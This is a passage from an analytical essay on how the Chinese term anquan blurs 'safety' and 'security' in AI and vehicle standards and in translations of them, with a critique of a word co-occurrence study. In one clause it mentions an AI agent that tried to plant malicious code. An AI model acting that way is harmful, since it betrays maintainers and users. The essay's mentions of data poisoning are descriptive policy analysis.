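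The paper also contains a small example of the opposite problem, where Chinese makes a distinction more neatly than English. Zhao's Chinese uses foreseeable 误用 (using something wrongly) for safety and 滥用 (abusing something) for security, while the English version has "misuse" for both. This matters because the usual tests for telling safety from security disagree about misuse.

### The car with the forged update

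Zhao's main argument concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, facts that would make the argument fail even if all its evidence were true.

In Zhao's example, the developers of a self-driving car claim to have a remedy for every dangerous situation they have identified. They may have listed pedestrians at night, a dirty camera and a failed brake sensor, and tested the car against each. But the car receives software updates over the air and checks a digital signature to make sure they are genuine. An attacker gets past the check and installs a forged update that changes a threshold in the perception software. The car might then brake for a pedestrian only if the software detects one with much higher confidence than before.

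The car now runs different software from what the developers tested, so a security failure has invalidated the safety claim, even though they tested honestly and the list of dangers may have been complete.

Suppose the review papers are in Chinese and describe the matter only as an anquan problem (安全问题). Reviewers with a background in safety will ask whether the hazard analysis covers enough situations. They may not ask for a threat model, which sets out who might attack the car, how, and with what abilities. They also may not ask for evidence that the signature check works, or that nobody can tamper with the software before it reaches the car. Reviewers could still find the weakness, but Zhao argues that the wording makes them less likely to raise it.

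This is plausible, though Zhao offers it as an illustration and cites no real review that went wrong this way. The example also leaves out that Chinese vehicle standards distinguish 功能安全, functional safety, from 信息安全, which three of them translate as "cybersecurity". A reviewer who reads either compound knows which specialist to call. The danger is in documents that use anquan alone, and in newer fields, such as AI, where usage of the compounds hasn't settled.

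Having separate words for safety and security doesn't guarantee that people ask the right question, either. Zhao quotes the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", from English-language work dating back to 2013, and guidance in which a British security agency warns that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. English-speaking engineers evidently needed to be told this too. Separate words can even widen the gap if the safety team and the security team each assume that the other is responsible for the update system.

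### The objections

Zhao answers three objections. The first, which Zhao rightly treats as the strongest, is that anquan is already part of the names of laws, standards, degrees and professional qualifications, so it may be too late to change. Zhao replies that new papers, textbooks and project documents can make the change while the old names stay as they are. Zhao adds that delay makes the problem worse, because the ambiguous word gets built into forms, checklists and databases, where no context shows which meaning is intended.

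The reply shows that the proposal is possible, but it says too little about the drawbacks. For years, students would learn the term 网络安保 while 网络安全 was still used in the law, job advertisements and their own diplomas. Anyone searching the literature would have to try both terms. Zhao works at a school whose Chinese name, 国家网络安全学院, includes the old term and would have to keep it under the second rule. The benefit is also largest in general phrases such as "AI security", where the old names are weakest, so authors could reasonably adopt anbao there and leave the term for cybersecurity unchanged.

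Others may feel that anbao sounds wrong in computing because it suggests guards and public events. Zhao points out that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and argues that anbao's public associations are useful because security means protecting people and organisations as well as code. The comparison is only partly convincing. Those words named things that had no name yet, while anbao has to replace a word that every Chinese engineer already uses. Zhao also rejected anfang for its association with physical protection, which anbao partly shares. Anbao is also awkward as an adjective, so "Secure AI systems" in the UN title would be hard to translate with it, even using Zhao's glossary. These problems do not rule anbao out, because people get used to unfamiliar usage, and the nuclear and aviation terms show that anbao can work in a technical field.

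The remaining objection is that safety and security are so intertwined that separating them is artificial. Zhao's answer is the best of the three. Causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine, but doctors still need a word for each. Engineers can't study how a security failure leads to a safety failure if they have to describe it as anquan affecting anquan. With separate words, a report on the agent that tried to plant malicious code could describe a safety problem for the testers and a security problem for the maintainer.

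It is too early to judge whether the proposal will spread. Xinhua reports from August and October 2026, after the proposal, still use anquan for the AI Security Institute, but Zhao never asked journalists to change their usage. Official documents such as TC260's Framework 3.0 of September 2026 don't test the proposal either, since Zhao doesn't propose changing the state's terms. New engineering papers with anbaoxing in their titles and keywords would be evidence that it is spreading. Zhao expects it will take years to tell and accepts that the word will fall out of use if it doesn't help.

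### No word for political control

Zhao's two words separate accidents from attacks. Political control gets no word of its own, and the proposal doesn't discuss where it belongs.

If a company's engineers used Zhao's terms to describe how their chatbot meets the generative AI service standard, they would put wrong medical advice under anquan and monitoring for malicious input under anbao. A forbidden remark about the Party would belong under anquan if the chatbot made it unprompted and under anbao if a user deliberately elicited it, so the engineers would have to list the same remark under both terms.

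Under the proposal, the established official terms for political security (政治安全) and content security (内容安全) would keep the word anquan. This is despite Zhao writing that security includes protecting "social order", which might put political content under anbao. Engineers would then use anquan to mean safety in their own writing, while quoting regulations that use it to mean something much broader.

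The omission of government survival is understandable in a paper for engineers, who don't have to consider it when designing a braking system. It matters more to foreigners who read Chinese papers on AI policy. If Zhao's usage spread, a translator could write "security" for anbao and "safety" for anquan almost automatically, and would seldom have to guess whether a text was about attackers. But "safety" would also look more exact, so readers would have less reason to suspect that a Chinese paper on "AI safety" might include tests of whether a model avoids criticising the Party. Huawei's paper on its retrained DeepSeek model, whose name ends in "Safe", included such tests.

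## How to tell which meaning a document has

Readers can usually tell from six signs whether anquan in a document refers to attacks, accidents or political control. Most people encounter the least reliable signs first. From most to least reliable, the signs are the list of risks, the tests and thresholds, who must do what, the compound that contains anquan, the issuing body and the English title.

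GB/T 45652-2025, the national standard on training data for generative AI, is a useful test of these signs because they point to different meanings. China issued it on the same day as the generative AI service standard, under the title 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范.

### The list of risks

Many Chinese AI documents list the dangers their drafters had in mind. The list is the best evidence of what anquan means in a document, because it in effect defines the word as freedom from those dangers.

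But the list may be in another document. TC260's 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 had an appendix of 29 risks, starting with content that violates socialist core values. The final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), has no such appendix. A note defines "illegal and unhealthy information" by referring to the list in the service standard, so someone who reads only GB/T 45652 will find encryption, backups and poisoned data, but nothing about subversion.

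A document's list of risks shows which ones the drafters considered, but not which ones worried them most. The AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, doesn't rank its risks.

### Tests and thresholds

Tests show which risks a company has to do something about. The table gives some of the checks in GB/T 45652.

| What assessors check | Result they look for | Needed to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content in each data source | no more than 5 percent | yes |
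| At least 4,000 training items, by hand | at least 96 percent free of risky content | yes |
| At least 10 percent of the training data, by software | at least 98 percent free of risky content | yes |
| Protection of data in transit | encryption or similar measures | yes |
| Poisoned data | the company finds it and repairs or removes it | optional |
| Fine-tuning data that conflicts with human values | the company finds it and deals with it | optional |

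The tests in GB/T 45652 make it look much more like a content standard than its passage on attackers does. A company can pass without looking for poisoned data, but it fails if there is too much forbidden content. The passage on attackers describes two kinds of poisoning, one meant to make a model worse in general and one meant to make it fail on particular inputs, so an English reader might think the standard is mainly about security.

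Thresholds can mislead because drafters tend to set them for things that are easy to count. An assessor can count bad sentences, but there is no natural way to express a server's protection as a percentage. The lack of a number for attacks is therefore weak evidence that the drafters didn't care about them. Their decision to make the poisoning check optional is better evidence.

### Duties, compounds and issuers

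If a document has no tests, the duties it imposes are the next best guide. A requirement that engineers fix vulnerabilities suggests the document is concerned with attacks, while a requirement that users keep their own judgement suggests it is concerned with accidents. If staff have to learn which answers the law forbids, political control is probably part of the subject. But many duties serve all three purposes. For example, logs can help identify a thief, a careless employee or whoever approved a politically embarrassing answer.

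A compound is a reliable guide to the meaning of anquan when the compound itself has a settled meaning, such as functional safety (功能安全), but the most prominent compound in a title may be the least informative. The titles of TC260's 2025 standards begin with 网络安全技术 ("cybersecurity technology") whether the standards deal with servers or chatbot answers, because the phrase is the name of a series.

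Chinese also has no spaces to show where a compound ends. The last part of GB/T 45652's title, 数据安全规范, can mean a "data security" specification or an anquan specification for data. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025) uses the first reading, which makes the standard sound like it is about stolen or leaked files. The official English title, "Security specification for … data", uses the second.

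Knowing the issuing body helps if that body has a narrow remit. A reader could guess much of the state security minister's article from the minister's job, but TC260's remit is too wide for that. In August 2026 the committee issued advice for individual users of AI. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade group, summarises the advice, which covers inaccurate answers, bias and hallucinations. The English title uses "Cybersecurity" for the series and "Safety" for the advice, and only "Safety" describes the contents.

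### The English title

The English title comes last because a translator may choose it out of habit, or before seeing the full text. Even a careful publisher can be inconsistent. In November 2025, CSET used "Safety Specifications" in its translation of the draft training data standard, GB/T 45652. In May 2026, its translation of the service standard included a sentence recommending the final version of GB/T 45652 and the data annotation standard, GB/T 45674. That sentence used "Security Specifications" for GB/T 45652 but "Safety Specifications" for GB/T 45674.

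Both Chinese titles end in 安全规范, and both official English titles include "security specification". A reader of CSET's sentence would reasonably conclude that one standard is about accidents and the other about attackers. In the same sentence, CSET recommends the "Security Specifications" to readers interested in the "safety" of training data.

CSET gives no reason for the difference. The final GB/T 45652 describes poisoning in more detail than the draft, so "security" is defensible. But the final text also has stricter tests for content. The change may be a mistake.

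### Three more titles

The signs give fairly clear answers for three other documents from TC260, although readers can't freely get the full text of all of them.

| Document | Chinese title | English versions in use | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45958-2025 | 网络安全技术 人工智能计算平台安全框架 | "Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform"; "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms" | attacks |
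| GB/T 45674-2025 | 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范 | "Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification"; "Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications" | accidents, with some political control |
| TC260-005 | 人工智能应用伦理安全指引1.0 | "Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0"; "Ethical Security Guidelines"; "AI ethics guidelines" | accidents |

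#### Computing platforms

GB/T 45958, which took effect on 1 February 2026, covers the hardware and software on which companies develop and run AI. ChineseStandard, an online reseller, charges $369 for an English translation made to order. Its free preview leaves out the appendix containing the examples of risks, which are the best sign of what anquan means in the standard.

Judging by the rest of the preview, "security" is still very probably the right word, although the appendix could include some accidents, such as hardware failures. The contents list covers identity management, passwords, logs, monitoring and audits, and divides responsibility among the providers of platforms, data, models and applications. Nothing in it concerns what a chatbot may say. The cited standards are about protecting networks, cloud services, personal information and network data. Akin Gump's *Information Security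 Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary of the draft, likewise mentions security modules and service interfaces.

The preview is inconsistent, since Chapter 5 is "Safety Features" in the contents list but the same subject is "security functions" in the sentence on the standard's scope. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms* (2025) omits anquan, so readers can't tell from it what kind of framework this is. The database files the standard under "cybersecurity regulation", a label that fits this standard much better than it fits the service standard.

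#### Data annotation

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025) names four main problems, which are stolen data, leaked data, poisoned data and models that generate risky content. Judging by this list alone, a reader would probably call it a security standard. CSET had found no public copy of the final version by December 2025, but the news service MLex hosts the full Chinese text, as it does for GB/T 45652.

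One chapter does fit that description. It requires companies to fix vulnerabilities in their annotation platforms, keep logs and control who enters the room where annotators work. The draft also recommended Chinese-made platforms, but the final version calls only for anquan ones.

Most of the other requirements are about answers. The standard has separate rules for ordinary annotation and for 安全性数据标注, the examples of acceptable answers to risky questions. It recommends at least 200 such examples for each risk in the service standard, or 6,200 in all. These examples should make up at least 3 percent of the annotated data. The draft had recommended 30 percent, though only of the data for fine-tuning. If more than 5 percent of the examples in a batch fail the check, the company must discard the batch. The rule for ordinary annotation is stricter, and the company must discard the whole batch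 if a spot check finds any forbidden content.

The duties are less conclusive evidence of which meaning is intended. Some people write the annotations, others review them, an arbitrator settles disagreements and a supervisor watches the process. Nobody may both write and review in the same task. This separation would help against a saboteur, but it is also ordinary quality control.

The standard's sample questions show more clearly how it uses anquan. In one, a user wants to download pirated software, and the approved answer refuses and cites copyright law. In another, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The approved answer explains that physics rules it out, while the rejected answer gives instructions, including a step on 安全性和可靠性, "safety and reliability", with advice on safety valves and overload protection. Anquan has its plain engineering sense in that step, but the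 standard classes the whole answer as an anquan failure because the answer contradicts basic science.

None of the sample questions is political. Political control comes in only through the service standard's list, so a reader has to open a second document to find it. Even including the listed risks, most are accidents, so CSET's "safety" suits the standard better than the official "security".

Searching for "safety" or "security" would be unreliable even within one translation. CSET's translation of the draft renders 安全性数据标注 as "safety data annotation" in the definitions, "security-related annotated data" in the rules on access, and "safety and security data annotation" in the chapter on annotation rules. An English reader could easily think companies have to manage three kinds of data.

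#### Ethics

TC260-005 has the least settled English title. When the draft was open for comment in April 2026, LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026) used "ethical security". MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards-setting body issues draft AI ethics guidelines* omitted anquan from its headline but used "ethical security guidelines" in its summary.

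The final version came out on 19 May. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), a China Daily report, gave the guidelines' title as "Ethics-Safety Guidelines". *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (Mok, 2026), written for a legal journal, used the same title. So did SESEC, although it had used "ethical security risks" when describing an earlier TC260 guideline on AI ethics. "Ethics-Safety" is awkward, but it is better than "ethical security", which readers could take to mean the ethics of hacking.

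Mok's translation is available only to subscribers. The best free guide in English is SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation of the committee's own summary. It lists six kinds of impact:

- weaker human control
- disruption of public order
- overreliance on AI
- prejudice and polarisation
- harm to life, health and privacy
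- strain on the environment

Under the guidelines, developers should not pursue performance metrics alone. Service providers should let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and be able to intervene in an emergency, while users should use AI "rationally". One of the nine principles is about preventing crime and abuse, but most of the summary is about unintended harm. How much political control the guidelines involve depends on what they count as public order, which the summary covers in only one line.

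The TC260 AI ethics-safety guidelines contain no thresholds that would settle which meaning of *anquan* applies. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led international organisation, carried a report that quotes a description of the guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document". According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), they create no new rules. "Safety" is the better translation here, but the guidelines are poor evidence of what China requires companies to do.

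### Counting anquan by computer

Researchers who count words across many documents can't check each one for these signs, so how they treat anquan can affect their results. One example is *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang's January 2026 study of securitisation, the process by which politicians present an issue as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures.

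Guo and Zhang compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. They name the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative as examples. Software divided the Chinese into words, with the help of a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. A program then moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which words appeared together. It scored each pair with this formula:

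NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. The program linked words with high enough scores, and kept some links for important words such as "AI" and "safety" based on raw counts.

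| Texts | Closest neighbours | What Guo and Zhang conclude |
|---|---|---|
| EU, "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | AI is a product to certify |
| US, "safety" | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | AI is a system to make work well |
| China, anquan | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) | AI is infrastructure to keep in political order |

They also found that anquan has more links than any other word in the Chinese network. They call it a "super-node" that connects technical words such as "model" and "data" with "society" and "governance". They argue that the three governments use the same words to mean different things, which makes international coordination much harder than it looks.

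In the main text, Guo and Zhang translate anquan as both "safety" and "security", but the appendix table, which counts it 196 times, uses only "safety". Changing that to "security" would not alter the scores, because the program counted the Chinese word. Readers would, however, compare the 196 with the counts of "security" in the other texts instead of the counts of "safety". The EU texts have "safety" 154 times and "security" 93 times, and the American texts have them 26 and 25 times. Raw counts prove little because the three sets of texts differ in size, but the new label alone would make China look more preoccupied with "security" than with "safety". In a paper about securitisation, that would also seem to support the theory.

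The finding that anquan is a super-node is more open to doubt. By the paper's figures, anquan is linked to 14 of the 49 other words in the Chinese network. In both the EU and American networks, "safety" has 14 links and "security" has 12. If a program treated the two English words as one, as Chinese does, the combined word would have between 13 and 26 links, depending on how many neighbours they share. The words with the most links are now "high risk" in the EU network, with 18, and "risk" in the American one, with 19. So "safety/security" might well rank first in all three networks, and the special position of anquan could reflect Chinese vocabulary rather than the Chinese state.

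Splitting anquan by context could change the result in the other direction. A researcher could mark each occurrence as being about attacks, accidents or political control. If the uses near "model" and "data" differed in meaning from those near "society", the bridge between technology and politics would largely disappear. The researchers' argument would be much stronger if the same uses often covered both.

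The link with stability would need the same treatment. Guo and Zhang take it as confirming that anquan in practice means keeping social order. But in Article 13 of China's generative AI measures, anquan appears next to "stable", which there means only that the service keeps running. The sample is also tiny. Each occurrence of a word falls into 15 overlapping windows, so the 135 windows containing "stability" suggest about nine occurrences. Reclassifying a few of them could change which neighbouring word ranks first.

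Some weaknesses have causes other than translation. "Robustness", the closest neighbour of "safety" in the American texts, appears in only 15 windows, so it seems to occur just once. The EU's link between safety and health is based on far more text, and no Chinese word affects it. "Content" would probably also remain important in the Chinese network if anquan were treated differently, because its importance depends mostly on links with other words, such as the words for generating and labelling.

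Running the same program on a Chinese translation of the EU's AI Act could separate the effects of language from those of politics. If anquan also connected technical and social words there, we could learn little from the super-node about how China governs AI.
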